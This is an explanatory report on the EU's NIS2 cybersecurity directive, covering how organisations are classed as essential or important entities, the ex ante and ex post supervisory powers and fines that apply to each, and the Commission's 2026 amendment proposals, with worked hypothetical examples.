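# Supervision in advance and supervision on evidence: essential and important entities under NIS2, and the comparison with general-purpose AI models

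## What does NIS2 require, and what do "ex ante" and "ex post" supervision mean?

NIS2 is the European Union's general law on the cybersecurity of organisations whose failure would disrupt public services or the economy. It applies mainly to medium-sized and larger organisations in 18 sectors, including energy, transport, health, drinking water, public administration and food. Its legal text, *Directive (EU) 2022/2555 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), replaced a narrower 2016 directive, NIS1.

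NIS2 divides the organisations it covers, which it calls "entities", into two classes, essential and important, broadly according to their size and how critical their sector is. Both classes have the same security duties, but they differ in how closely public authorities supervise them and how heavily they can be fined. This report compares them with general-purpose AI models because the EU's AI Act also divides those models into two classes, with and without systemic risk.

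### From directive to national law

An EU directive such as NIS2 requires member states to achieve a result, and each state writes its own law to do so, a step called transposition. NIS2 therefore applies to a water company only through its own country's law, and the company answers to an authority in that country. Article 5 also lets member states adopt or keep stricter rules than those in NIS2, provided they are consistent with EU law. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, accordingly cautions that the details of supervision depend on national legislation.

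Member states had until 17 October 2024 to transpose NIS2 into national law. Few met the deadline, according to The Record's *EU takes member states to court over unimplemented cybersecurity law*. In July 2026 the European Commission took Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to the EU's Court of Justice over the delay. The Brussels Times' *EU takes four states to court over cybersecurity law failures* reports that the Commission asked for a lump sum, plus daily penalties until each country has notified complete transposition. France's National Assembly passed its bill only in late 2026, by 464 votes to 64. When Alliancy's *NIS 2* reported the result, deputies and senators still had to agree on a common text and hold final votes.

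Each member state must appoint two kinds of public body. Competent authorities supervise organisations by checking whether they comply, and can order changes or seek fines. Computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs) watch for threats, send out warnings, receive incident reports and assist organisations under attack. A CSIRT may be part of a competent authority, so the same institution can both supervise an organisation and help it.

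The authorities also need to know whom they supervise, so Article 3 requires every covered organisation to submit its name, address, sector, contact details and the internet address ranges it uses. Organisations must report any changes within two weeks.

### The duties that both classes share

Article 21 is the core of the law. It obliges essential and important entities alike to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures against risks to the network and information systems on which they depend. The European Parliament and Council did not write a technical standard into the article. They listed ten subjects that every organisation has to deal with:

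- risk analysis and information security policies
- incident handling
- backups, disaster recovery and crisis management
- the security of suppliers
- secure purchase, development and maintenance of systems
- ways of assessing whether the measures work
- basic cyber hygiene and training
- cryptography
- staff security, access control and the management of equipment
- multi-factor authentication and secure communications, where appropriate

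The measures have to protect the physical surroundings of the systems as well, so a flooded server room counts along with a hacker.

How much an organisation must do under each heading depends on its exposure to risk, its size, the likelihood and severity of incidents, the state of the art and the cost. An important entity with badly exposed systems may therefore have to do more on some points than an essential entity with few such systems. An organisation that finds a shortfall must correct it without undue delay, whether or not an authority has noticed. The Commission must set more detailed technical requirements for some digital businesses, such as cloud and data centre providers.

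Article 23 requires organisations to report significant incidents to their CSIRT or, in some countries, to the competent authority. An incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption to the organisation's services, severe financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to other people.

| Report | Latest time | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the organisation becomes aware of the incident | Whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act, and whether other countries could feel the effects |
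| Incident notification | 72 hours after the organisation becomes aware of the incident | A first assessment of severity and impact, with technical traces of the attack where available |
| Final report | One month after the incident notification | A detailed description, the likely cause, the countermeasures and any cross-border impact |

The deadlines for the early warning and the notification both run from when the company discovers the incident. A company that discovers a significant incident at nine o'clock on Monday 2 March must send the early warning by nine on Tuesday and the notification by nine on Thursday. If it sends the notification on that Thursday, 5 March, the final report is due by 5 April. If the incident is still going on then, the company sends a progress report instead, and the final report is due within a month of its handling the incident. Providers of trust services,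 such as electronic signatures, have only 24 hours to send the notification.

The European Commission's *Directive on measures for a high common level of cybersecurity*, a set of answers to common questions, explains that companies report incidents in stages because a quick warning may keep an incident from spreading, while useful lessons take longer to draw. The company can also use the early warning to ask for help, and the CSIRT or authority should reply within 24 hours where it can. Notifying does not in itself increase the company's liability.

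Where these reports are sent may change. In October 2026, the member states agreed a position on simpler cyber reporting, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They want one national entry point in each country instead of the single EU-level one originally planned, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Negotiations with the European Parliament had not yet begun.

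Article 20 requires an organisation's management body to approve the Article 21 measures and oversee their implementation. National law must make it possible to hold members of that body liable when the organisation breaches Article 21. Members must also undergo training. According to ILR, the Luxembourg regulator, this is because directors need enough knowledge to judge the measures they approve.

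None of these three articles sets a lower standard for important entities. ILR describes the level of supervision as the main difference between the classes.

### Before and after what?

"Ex ante" and "ex post" are Latin for "from before" and "from after". In NIS2, the dividing point is when an authority obtains some sign that an organisation may be breaking the rules. Authorities can carry out ex ante checks without such a sign, but they can begin ex post supervision only once they have one.

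The European Parliament and Council set out this division in recital 122, one of the numbered paragraphs that precede and explain the articles of an EU law. Essential entities face a "comprehensive ex ante and ex post" regime, while important entities face a "light, ex post only" one. Article 32, on essential entities, never uses the phrase "ex ante", but it gives authorities powers such as random checks and regular audits, which they can use without first suspecting a breach. Under Article 33, on important entities, the authority acts when it has "evidence, indication or information" that the entity allegedly does not comply.

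Under Recital 122, authorities have no general obligation to supervise important entities, and these entities need not "systematically document compliance" with the security rules. They still need some written records, because Article 21 requires both essential and important entities to have policies on risk analysis. Once an authority has opened a case, it can ask an important entity for its documented policies and for proof that it applied them.

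Ex ante supervision under NIS2 applies to organisations that are already operating. Readers who know the term from AI policy often take it to mean approval before release, which NIS2 does not require. A water utility, for example, must register its details, but it does not need permission under NIS2 before it pumps water, and inspectors visit once it is already at work. Article 24 comes closest to prior approval, since it allows member states to require essential or important entities to use certified technology products or services, but that condition applies to the equipment. The term had the same sense under NIS1, when, as the European Commission recalls, search engines, cloud services and online marketplaces were exempt from ex ante supervisory measures.

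Under ex post supervision, an authority can act when it learns that an important entity has neglected its duties, even if no attack has happened. Conversely, a company that has done everything Article 21 requires may still suffer an incident. ILR warns important entities that it may ask for more information on their security measures after an incident. Essential entities face such questions too, because they are subject to both ex ante and ex post supervision.

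Under ex ante supervision, authorities can check an essential entity at any time, but they do not watch it constantly, and it may wait a long time for its first check. NIS2 provides for regular audits of essential entities but sets no interval between them. Under Recital 124, authorities may sort essential entities into risk categories and decide for each category how often to inspect, what kind of audit to use and how much information to request.

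### An ordinary year at two companies

Two hypothetical companies operate in a country whose law follows the directive closely. One supplies drinking water to a city, and the other makes frozen meals and sells them wholesale. Each employs 900 people, and at that size the water utility is an essential entity and the food manufacturer is an important one. Over the year, neither company has a significant incident, and no one gives the authority reason to doubt either of them.

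The year starts similarly for both companies. In January each board approves revised security measures, and its members attend a training day. In February the food manufacturer changes its internet provider and sends the authority its new IP address ranges within two weeks. In April the CSIRT warns both companies of a flaw in a widely used remote-access program, and both install the fix.

The CSIRT may also scan the systems that each company exposes to the internet, even though the manufacturer is an important entity and no one suspects it of anything. Under Article 11, the purpose of these scans is to find weak or badly configured systems and tell the company about them, which is different from the purpose of an inspection. The scans must not be intrusive or disturb the service. This year the CSIRT finds nothing at either company.

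In May the authority writes to the water utility and asks for its risk analysis and a description of its security measures. The authority has to state the purpose of the request and specify the information it wants. According to ILR, essential entities in Luxembourg have to provide documents like these regularly, while important entities do not. In June an independent firm audits the systems that control the utility's pumps and the authority receives the results. The utility pays for the audit, as it normally must when an independent body carries out a targeted audit. In October two inspectors arrive for a random check and look at firewalls and network connections. They find no infringement, so by December the utility has received no order or fine, though it has spent staff time and money on being supervised.

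If the authority placed another utility of the same size in a low-risk category, that utility might receive one request for documents in a year, or none.

The food manufacturer hears nothing from the authority after February. Its staff still test the backups, review who has access to which systems and question suppliers about their security, because Article 21 applies all year. No public official checks that they do. If they had stopped testing the backups in March, the authority would probably not have known by December unless somebody had told it. At the water utility, the October inspectors might have asked for the test records, though the June auditors might well not have, since they came to look at pump controls.

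## Which organisations are essential and which are important?

The water utility and the food manufacturer described above have the same number of staff but fall into different classes because of what they do. Most companies can work out their class under Article 3 of NIS2 from their own activities and accounts, without waiting for an authority to decide. A few types of organisation are essential regardless of size, and member states can classify others as essential case by case.

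### The questions in order

NIS2 has two lists of sectors. Annex I contains the "sectors of high criticality": energy, transport, banking, financial market infrastructure, health, drinking water, waste water, digital infrastructure, IT services for businesses, public administration and space. Annex II contains "other critical sectors": postal services, waste management, chemicals, food, some kinds of manufacturing, digital providers such as search engines, and research. Under each sector, NIS2 lists types of organisation, and an organisation has to match one of them to be covered. The food entry, for instance, covers wholesalers and industrial producers, so a restaurant is outside it.

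An organisation can find its class by taking these questions in order and stopping at the first one that settles the matter:

1. Has a member state identified it as a critical entity under Directive (EU) 2022/2557, a companion law on the physical resilience of vital services? If so, it is essential at any size.
2. Does it match a type in Annex I or Annex II? If not, it is in neither class.
3. Is it a central government body, a qualified trust service provider (an officially approved issuer of electronic signatures and the like), a registry for a top-level domain such as .fr, or a provider of domain name system (DNS) services, which translate web addresses into the numbers that computers use? If so, it is essential at any size. Public telecoms providers are essential from medium size upwards.
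4. Has a member state designated it as essential under Article 2(2), points (b) to (e)? If so, it is essential. The same goes for organisations that a state had identified as operators of essential services before 16 January 2023, usually under NIS1, if the state chooses to carry them over.
5. Is it in Annex I and larger than a medium-sized enterprise? If so, it is essential.
6. Is it at least medium-sized? If so, it is important. This catches medium-sized organisations in Annex I and both medium-sized and large ones in Annex II.
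7. Is it a small telecoms or trust service provider, or has a member state designated it as important? If so, it is important. Other small organisations are outside both classes.

Banks appear in Annex I, but a separate EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, governs cybersecurity in finance. Under Article 4 of NIS2, such a sector law replaces the NIS2 rules, including those on supervision, where its requirements are at least equivalent.

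### How to measure size

The size ceilings come from Commission Recommendation 2003/361/EC, the EU's general definition of small and medium-sized enterprises.

| Size class | Staff | Financial ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Fewer than 50 | Turnover or balance sheet total of no more than EUR 10 million |
| Medium-sized | Fewer than 250 | Turnover of no more than EUR 50 million, or balance sheet total of no more than EUR 43 million |

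A company has to meet the staff condition and at least one of the two financial conditions to stay within a size class. It therefore outgrows the medium-sized class if it has 250 or more staff, or if it exceeds both EUR 50 million in turnover and EUR 43 million in balance sheet total.

An electricity trader with 60 staff, a turnover of EUR 400 million and a balance sheet total of EUR 30 million is medium-sized and therefore important. If its balance sheet total grows to EUR 45 million, it becomes large and therefore essential, even if it has gained no customers. Under the Recommendation, a company changes size class only after exceeding or falling below a ceiling for two consecutive accounting years.

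Staff numbers are full-time equivalents, and a company in a group normally has to add the figures of the companies that control it or that it controls. A small subsidiary can therefore count as large. Recital 16 allows member states to soften this rule for a subsidiary that is independent of its group, for example because it runs its own network and information systems.

NIS2 also drops the Recommendation's rule that a company normally cannot count as small or medium-sized if public bodies control a quarter or more of it. A town's waterworks therefore faces the same size test as a private one.

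### Five organisations

An electricity supplier with 300 staff and a turnover of EUR 90 million is an essential entity. Supplying electricity is an Annex I activity, and a company with 300 staff is above the ceiling for medium-sized enterprises regardless of its turnover or balance sheet. If it had 200 staff and the same turnover, its class would depend on its balance sheet.

A hospital with 120 staff is also in Annex I, but it is classed as important because it is medium-sized. Its size would make it essential only if its turnover and balance sheet total both exceeded the ceilings, which is unlikely for such a small hospital, or if it belonged to a larger hospital group whose figures it had to add to its own.

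A food manufacturer with 5,000 staff is an important entity. Annex II has no size above which a company becomes essential, so the manufacturer would stay in this more lightly supervised class even if it grew to 50,000 staff. It could still become essential if its government identified it as a critical entity under Directive 2022/2557, which also covers large-scale food production.

The same rule makes a very large online marketplace an important entity by default. In recital 140, the Parliament and Council asked the Commission to assess whether "very large online platforms" within the scope of NIS2 could be essential entities. These are platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which the Commission designates under the Digital Services Act. The Commission is to make this assessment in its periodic reviews of NIS2, the first of which is due by October 2027. A company that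 runs a marketplace qualifies as essential if it also runs a large cloud service, because that is an Annex I activity.

DNS providers are essential whatever their size, so one with five staff qualifies. The definition covers providers that answer address queries for the public and those that run name servers for other people's domains. A small web-hosting firm that manages its customers' domains may well meet it.

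### Size and sector as measures of harm

So a five-person firm is in the stricter class, while a manufacturer with 5,000 staff is in the lighter one. Whether that makes sense depends on how much harm an outage at each would cause: how many people would lose the service, how soon they would suffer, whether they could get it elsewhere, and how many other organisations need it to operate.

Staff numbers and turnover don't directly measure any of these things. They are a fair guide within one sector, since an electricity supplier with 2,000 staff usually has more customers than one with 100, but they are much less reliable across sectors. A hospital needs many staff for each patient, while an automated waterworks needs few for each household, so far more people may depend on a waterworks with 120 staff than on a hospital with the same number.

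The division into two annexes corrects part of this. If the food manufacturer stops production, shops can usually sell other brands, but households cannot switch to another water pipe. An outage at the marketplace could cost its sellers a great deal, but most buyers could shop elsewhere for a few days. These differences support putting some very large companies in the class with lighter supervision.

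The weakness of the annexes is that they treat every company of a listed type alike. A factory that makes most of a country's infant formula and one that makes biscuits are both Annex II food producers, although parents might be unable to buy formula if the first stopped production.

The Parliament and Council accepted rough measures because under NIS1 each member state had decided for itself which operators met the criteria for essential services, and the results differed widely between countries. According to recital 7, a single size rule removes those differences and gives companies legal certainty. A company knows its staff numbers and turnover, but it often does not know how many other organisations would fail without it, and it could dispute an authority's estimate for years.

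Other EU law uses closer measures of harm. When governments identify critical entities under Directive 2022/2557, they consider the number of users, market share, the area affected and the alternatives available. They can do this because they examine candidates individually, which would be a great deal of work for every organisation NIS2 covers.

A company's size can be a poor measure of the size of its service, as electricity generation shows. Annex I includes electricity producers without setting a minimum output. heise online's *Cybersecurity* describes a controversy over whether even small solar installations can bring their owners under NIS2. The panels on its roof could bring a medium-sized company in an unrelated trade under the directive. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would cover only producers that have more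 than 1 megawatt of total generating capacity and also meet the ordinary size test. The Commission argues that this would capture the producers whose loss or outside control could matter to the electricity grid.

### What designation can repair

Article 3 can err in both directions. A small supplier on which a whole region depends may be important, or outside NIS2 altogether, while a giant whose failure would be felt across the continent may be in the lighter class. The reply is that member states can designate individual organisations as essential. Article 2(2) gives them four grounds:

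- (b) the organisation is the only provider in the country of a service that critical social or economic activities need
- (c) disruption of its service could have a significant impact on public safety, public security or public health
- (d) disruption could create a significant systemic risk, especially across borders
- (e) the organisation is critical because of its particular importance, nationally or regionally, for its sector or for other sectors that depend on it

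These grounds concern harm directly, and they apply whether the organisation is too small for the stricter class or listed in the wrong annex. If the hospital with 120 staff has the only emergency department on an island, its government can designate it under point (c). The infant formula factory could qualify under point (b) if it were the only one in the country.

Designation works best where everyone already knows that there is no substitute, and less well where the dependence is hidden. Many companies may rely on the same small IT contractor without knowing of one another, and the authority may find out only when the contractor fails. Designation under Article 2(2) is also limited to the types of entity listed in the annexes. To cover a small firm that sells laboratory software to most of a country's hospitals but provides no listed service, the government would have to go further than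 NIS2 in its own law.

Under Article 26, an online marketplace falls under the jurisdiction of the country where it has its main establishment. That country would presumably have to designate it, even though most of its customers may live elsewhere. Using designation widely would also undermine the purpose of the size rule somewhat, because each government's judgement brings back a little of the national variation that NIS2 was meant to remove.

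The Commission should be able to measure how far governments rely on the power to designate organisations. Competent authorities had to report to it by 17 April 2025, and must do so every two years after that, giving the number of organisations designated, their sectors, the services they provide and the ground used in each case. A country that reports almost no designations is in practice relying on size, sector and type alone.

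### How many organisations are in each class

The same notifications to the Commission must include the number of essential and important entities in each sector. Member states had to draw up their lists of these entities by 17 April 2025 and must review them at least every two years. A list that depends on registration will miss organisations that fail to register.

The most recent national figure is from France. In November 2026, during the debate on the French bill, digital minister Anne Le Hénanff said that it would apply to more than 18,000 entities, as Alliancy reported. Her figure combines essential and important entities. It is an expectation, and the number eventually registered may differ.

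### The Commission's small mid-cap proposal

On 20 January 2026 the European Commission proposed amendments to NIS2, COM(2026) 13, that would raise the size at which an Annex I organisation becomes essential. They would do this by adding a new category, the small mid-cap, for companies that are too large to be medium-sized but have fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of at most EUR 150 million or a balance sheet total of at most EUR 129 million.

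Small mid-caps in Annex I would generally be classed as important. An Annex I company would be essential by size only if it had at least 750 staff, or if its turnover and balance sheet total both exceeded the new ceilings. The Commission expects the new category to reduce compliance costs for 22,500 companies, according to Bright Defense's *NIS2 Addresses EU Compliance Gaps*. By comparison, France expects to cover about 18,000 entities across both classes. Authorities would supervise the reclassified companies only ex post.

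The proposal would change the class of two of the five organisations.

| Organisation | Today | Under the proposal | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity supplier, 300 staff, EUR 90 million turnover | Essential | Important | It is a small mid-cap |
| Hospital, 120 staff | Important | Important | It is already below the existing ceiling |
| Food manufacturer, 5,000 staff | Important | Important | It is in Annex II |
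| Very large online marketplace | Important | Important | It is in Annex II |
| DNS provider, five staff | Essential | Outside both classes | The ordinary size test would apply to DNS providers |

The electricity supplier could still be essential if its government designated it as such, identified it as a critical entity, or kept it in the stricter class as a former operator of essential services. With fewer companies essential by default, these individual decisions would matter more, because a government that regards a 300-person supplier as vital would have to make one.

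The table's result for the hospital reflects only the size change. The Commission also wants to clarify which healthcare providers NIS2 covers, and the final wording of that amendment will affect some of them. The water utility from the previous section would stay essential because it has 900 staff, which is above the 750 threshold.

The DNS provider would see the largest change, going from the stricter class to having no duties under NIS2, if its turnover or balance sheet total is no more than EUR 10 million and no government designates it. A medium-sized DNS provider would become an important entity. The Commission justifies this by its goal of cutting administrative costs by 25 per cent overall and by 35 per cent for small and medium-sized enterprises. This justification does not address how much damage an outage at a small DNS provider could do. According to Bright Defense, the Commission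 estimates that the amendments as a whole would reduce the burden on 28,700 companies, 6,200 of them micro or small.

The Commission still supports treating some organisations as essential regardless of size. It proposes extending this status to providers of European Digital Identity Wallets, which people will use to prove who they are online, because an incident there could affect many public and private services. It proposes the same for providers of the equivalent wallets for businesses.

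The draft also appears to have a gap. The Commission would replace the general size rule in Article 3 but keep the separate rule for telecoms providers, which makes "medium-sized" providers essential. On a literal reading, a telecoms provider with 200 staff and a turnover of EUR 40 million would be essential under the telecoms rule. One with 400 staff and a turnover of EUR 100 million would be too large for that rule and too small for the new general one, so it would be classed as important. The Commission can hardly have intended lighter supervision for the larger provider, and the legislators could close the gap with a small change of wording.

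### Where the proposal stands

The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, must both agree to the amendments. In June 2026 Parliament was still preparing its first-reading position, according to BILL's *Amending the NIS 2 Directive*, a page on an unofficial legislative tracker. The Council's October position on cyber reporting concerns a separate proposal and does not settle its view on small mid-caps.

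The Commission presented the amendments together with a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act, which the member states were still changing at the end of the year. In December, *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security risks* (Kitson, 2026) reported that the member states had dropped a provision allowing the EU to name whole countries as cybersecurity risks.

Eurosmart (2026), an association of digital security companies, endorsed the small mid-cap change in its recommendations on the proposal. Members of the European Parliament may want a broader definition of small mid-caps. In February 2026, three committees voted for one in other legislation, according to the European Parliament's *Simplified rules for small "mid-cap" companies* (2026). It would cover companies with fewer than 1,000 staff and either a turnover of up to EUR 200 million or total assets of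 up to EUR 172 million.

Those figures would not carry over to NIS2 automatically, because the Commission's draft refers to the Commission's own recommendation for the definition. If the legislators adopted them for NIS2, the water utility with 900 staff could also become an important entity, provided it met one of the two financial conditions.

According to *New EU Cybersecurity Package* (Karniyevich, 2026), an analysis from the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, the Commission was aiming for political agreement by early 2027. Member states would have 12 months from the amendments' entry into force to change their national laws. Even if the negotiations keep to that timetable, the new classes are unlikely to apply before 2028. The electricity supplier remains essential until its country's law changes.

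## What may an authority do to each class?

If the electricity supplier with 300 staff became an important entity, its national authority could still inspect it, order an audit, tell it to correct a fault and fine it, but would first need some sign that the supplier was breaking the rules. Article 32 of NIS2 sets out the powers over essential entities and Article 33 the powers over important ones, and most appear in both.

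Both articles are minimum lists, and national law may add to them.

### Articles 32 and 33 compared

| Power | Essential entities | Important entities |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspections and off-site supervision | Yes | Yes, ex post |
| Random checks | Yes | No |
| Regular security audits | Yes | No |
| Targeted security audits | Yes | Yes, ex post |
| Ad hoc audits, for example after a significant incident | Yes | No |
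| Security scans | Yes | Yes, ex post |
| Requests for information, documents, data and proof that the entity applies its policies | Yes | Yes, ex post |
| Warnings | Yes | Yes |
| Orders to stop an infringement, correct faults or carry out an audit's recommendations | Yes | Yes |
| Orders to tell customers about a threat, or to publish details of an infringement | Yes | Yes |
| Monitoring officer | Yes | No |
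| Fines | Yes, with a higher ceiling | Yes, with a lower ceiling |
| Temporary suspension of a certification or authorisation | Yes, as a last resort | No |
| Temporary ban on a chief executive or legal representative | Yes, as a last resort | No |

A targeted audit concentrates on areas chosen using a risk assessment or other information about risk. The authority or the company may carry out the assessment. An ad hoc audit is a single audit outside any programme. A monitoring officer is someone the authority appoints for a fixed period to oversee how a company meets its security and reporting duties.

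The two articles are also worded slightly differently on binding instructions. Under Article 32, an authority can instruct an essential entity to take measures "necessary to prevent or remedy an incident", and can set deadlines for taking them and reporting back. Article 33 mentions only faults and infringements. On a literal reading, an authority could order a water utility to disconnect a vulnerable system before an attack even if the utility had broken no rule, but would have to find a fault or infringement before giving a food manufacturer the same order.

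### The same inspection, at a different time

*NIS 2 Essential and Important Entities*, a leaflet from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), lists the supervisory powers for each class in two columns. Inspections, targeted audits, scans and information requests appear in both. The column for important entities omits regular and ad hoc audits, and the words "ex post" recur in it.

Seeba, Valgre and Matulevičius (2025) reached a similar view through a different analysis in *Evaluating Organization Security*. They went through the directive clause by clause to work out who needs to know how secure an organisation is, and why. They concluded that the method of assessing security is much the same for both classes, even though the supervision differs.

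Six entries in the table apply only to essential entities, and three of them add little to an authority's powers. Random checks and regular audits are only ways of choosing when to look, and an authority with evidence against an important entity can usually order a targeted audit instead of an ad hoc one. The other three are the monitoring officer, the suspension and the management ban, which an authority cannot impose on an important entity unless national law goes further.

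The timing of supervision matters more often than those three measures do. If the water utility and the frozen food manufacturer both let engineers log in from home with only a password, inspectors may discover this at the utility on a random check, but at the manufacturer somebody has to report it first. Once a former employee reports it, inspectors can visit the manufacturer, ask the same questions and order the same correction.

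Inspectors need the same skills at essential and important entities. Under recital 125 of NIS2, they should be trained professionals who can find weaknesses in databases, hardware, firewalls, encryption and networks. Authorities should also avoid hampering an entity's business unnecessarily, so an inspector would not normally shut down a company's pumps to test them.

### Choosing whom to check

Since NIS2 sets no timetable for checks on essential entities, each authority has to decide whom to check first. Article 31 requires authorities to supervise "effectively" and lets member states allow them to prioritise by risk. Recital 124 suggests risk categories, which can come with a work programme that the authority reviews regularly, taking account of its staff and budget. National law may also set audit intervals.

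The following programme is invented, and so are all its numbers. An authority supervises 400 essential entities and has sorted them into three categories.

| Risk category | Entities | Information requests | On-site inspections | Independent audits | Security scans | Staff days a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40 | Every year | Every year | Every two years | Twice a year | 660 |
| Medium | 120 | Every two years | Every four years | Every four years | Every year | 690 |
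| Low | 240 | Every four years | Random checks on 12 entities a year | None planned | Every two years | 360 |

In the last column, the authority's staff are assumed to spend two days on an information request, ten on an inspection or random check, five on reading and following up an audit report, and one on a scan. For the high-risk category, that gives 80 days for 40 information requests, 400 for 40 inspections, 100 for 20 audits and 80 for 80 scans.

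The whole programme takes 1,710 days a year, or nine inspectors working 190 days each. If the authority treated all 400 entities as high-risk, it would need 6,600 days and about 35 inspectors. Few authorities could expect to quadruple their staff, so the ranking largely determines what ex ante supervision a company receives.

An entity in the low-risk category has a 5 per cent chance of a random check each year. If the authority draws the 12 names afresh every time, a given entity has about a 60 per cent chance (0.95^10) of going ten years without one. The entity is still classed as essential. The authority can move it up a category or send inspectors at any time, and it must answer an information request every four years. But its managers might see little difference between their position and that of an important entity.

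Much then depends on whether the risk ranking is right. Seeba and colleagues propose that authorities use the results of broad security evaluations to focus on high-risk organisations. But an authority will know least about the organisations it has not examined, so a company that describes its own security too favourably may stay in the low-risk category for years.

The 12 random checks help here because they test the ranking as well as the companies. If inspectors found serious faults at one of the 12, the authority could attribute that to chance, but faults at six would suggest that it had misjudged many of the other 228.

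Under Article 31, authorities can also set priorities in ex post supervision. An authority that receives 50 credible reports about important entities in a month can start with the entities where a failure would do the most harm. An important entity may therefore wait for an inspection even after a credible report.

### From a warning to a suspension

Suppose the inspectors who visit the water utility in October find engineers reaching the pump controls from home with only a password. The authority sends the utility its preliminary findings and gives it three weeks to respond. Article 32(8) requires a "reasonable time" for this but doesn't set a number of days. The utility replies that it has ordered a multi-factor authentication system. The authority considers the reply and issues a warning, with detailed reasons.

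By January the utility still has not installed the system. After hearing from the utility again, the authority issues a binding instruction to install the system by 31 March and confirm this in writing. It could also impose a fine or appoint a monitoring officer at this point. In April the inspectors return and find that nothing has changed. Because the instruction was ineffective, Article 32(5) now allows the authority to set a final deadline, and it chooses 31 May.

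If the utility misses that deadline as well, the authority can take two further steps:

- It can temporarily suspend a certification or authorisation for some or all of the utility's services, or ask the responsible body or court to do so.
- It can ask the responsible body or court to ban the chief executive or legal representative temporarily from managing the utility.

Either measure must end once the utility has done what the authority required. An authority cannot use either one against public administration bodies, so it cannot remove the head of a ministry this way.

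A suspension also requires a licence or certification to suspend. NIS2 does not require an operating licence, as the water utility's case showed, so the authority would have to look for one under another law. Even if it found a licence to supply water, suspending it could leave a city without water. The ban on the chief executive therefore seems a more usable threat against a company that customers cannot replace. For a cloud provider with many competitors, suspending a certification might be enough.

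An authority doesn't have to use the measures in Article 32(4) in sequence, and it can begin with an order or a fine if the infringement is grave enough. Only the suspension and the ban require earlier measures to have failed, and the text is a little unclear about which ones. Under Article 32(5), it is enough that warnings, instructions or certain orders have not worked. In recital 133, the European Parliament and Council call these two measures a last resort, for use after the other relevant enforcement measures "have been exhausted". A chief executive facing a ban could therefore argue that the authority should have tried a fine first.

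The utility has a right to see the preliminary findings and comment on them before each enforcement measure, except in emergencies. If attackers had already broken into the pump controls, the authority could order the utility to cut the connection at once, provided it could show that waiting for comments would hinder preventing or responding to the incident. The utility could still challenge the order in court afterwards.

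Article 32(7) tells authorities what to weigh when they choose a measure. They must consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, what damage it caused and how many users it affected. They must also consider whether the company acted deliberately or negligently, whether it had infringed before, what it did to limit the damage and how far the people responsible cooperated. Some conduct is serious in every case:

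- repeated violations
- failing to report or remedy a significant incident
- failing to correct faults after a binding instruction
- obstructing audits or monitoring that the authority ordered after finding an infringement
- giving false or grossly inaccurate information about security measures or incidents

The utility was therefore in a much worse position in April than in January, because it had ignored a binding instruction. In January it had a weak login system and a delayed order for a better one, which an authority might regard as an ordinary shortcoming.

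The same factors and rights of defence apply to important entities under Article 33(5). A case against the food manufacturer could follow the same course up to the binding instruction and the fine. After that, the authority could impose further fines or, if national law provides for them, periodic penalty payments, such as a set sum for each day the infringement continues. Under NIS2, it could not suspend the manufacturer's authorisations or seek a ban on its chief executive.

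### Who pays for an audit

An important entity must pay when an independent body carries out a targeted audit, just as the water utility paid for its June audit. The authority can decide otherwise in "duly substantiated cases", but NIS2 gives no examples.

A competitor or former employee may report an important entity, prompting the authority to order an audit. Even if the auditors find nothing wrong, the entity has to pay for the audit unless the authority makes an exception. An unfounded report seems a good reason to make one.

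NIS2 does not specify who pays when the authority carries out an audit itself, and it does not clearly address the cost of ad hoc audits. Both questions fall to national law. The answers affect what companies spend and which audits an authority chooses, since an authority with a small budget has a reason to prefer audits that someone else pays for.

### How high a fine can go

Article 34 requires countries to set a maximum fine for breaches of the security duties in Article 21 or the reporting duties in Article 23. For an essential entity, the maximum must be at least EUR 10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For an important entity, it must be at least EUR 7 million or 1.4 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher.

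| Worldwide turnover | Class | Percentage of turnover | Fixed sum | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUR 300 million | Essential | EUR 6 million | EUR 10 million | EUR 10 million |
| EUR 300 million | Important | EUR 4.2 million | EUR 7 million | EUR 7 million |
| EUR 2 billion | Essential | EUR 40 million | EUR 10 million | EUR 40 million |
| EUR 2 billion | Important | EUR 28 million | EUR 7 million | EUR 28 million |

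In both classes, the percentage exceeds the fixed sum once turnover passes EUR 500 million, where 2 per cent is EUR 10 million and 1.4 per cent is EUR 7 million. The ceiling for an important entity is therefore always 70 per cent of the ceiling for an essential entity with the same turnover, a fairly small gap compared with the difference in supervision. As the table shows, a very large important entity can face a much bigger fine than a smaller essential one.

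The relevant turnover is that of the whole "undertaking", a term from EU competition law that can cover an entire corporate group. The electricity supplier has a turnover of EUR 90 million, so on its own it would face a ceiling of EUR 10 million. If it belonged to a group with a turnover of EUR 2 billion, its ceiling would be EUR 40 million.

For the smallest companies, the fixed sum can far exceed annual turnover. A five-person DNS provider with a turnover of EUR 800,000 is an essential entity today, and its maximum fine is more than twelve times that turnover. An authority would struggle to justify a fine near that level, because every fine must be proportionate and reflect the factors in Article 32(7).

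A fine comes on top of an order to correct the fault, so a company that pays must still correct it. Each country sets its own penalties for other breaches, such as failing to register. If a data protection authority has already fined a company under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, the cybersecurity authority cannot fine it again for the same conduct but can still issue orders. Each country also decides whether its authorities may fine public bodies. Some governments may see little point in doing so, since the money would only move from one public account to another.

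### A certificate in place of an audit

In January 2026, the European Commission proposed limiting one of these powers. Under a new Article 24(5), a company could obtain a European certificate for its "cyber posture", the overall state of its security measures. If the certificate showed that the company met certain requirements, authorities could no longer subject it to regular or targeted audits on those requirements.

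The bar would cover only the audits in Article 32(2)(b) and Article 33(2)(b). Authorities could still inspect a certified company, scan its systems and ask for documents and proof. They could also audit anything the certificate did not cover. Under the proposed Article 24(6), a certificate would not affect a company's responsibility to comply with NIS2, so a certified company that neglected its backups could still receive an order or a fine. Article 32(7) already requires authorities to consider a company's adherence to approved certification mechanisms when they decide on such measures.

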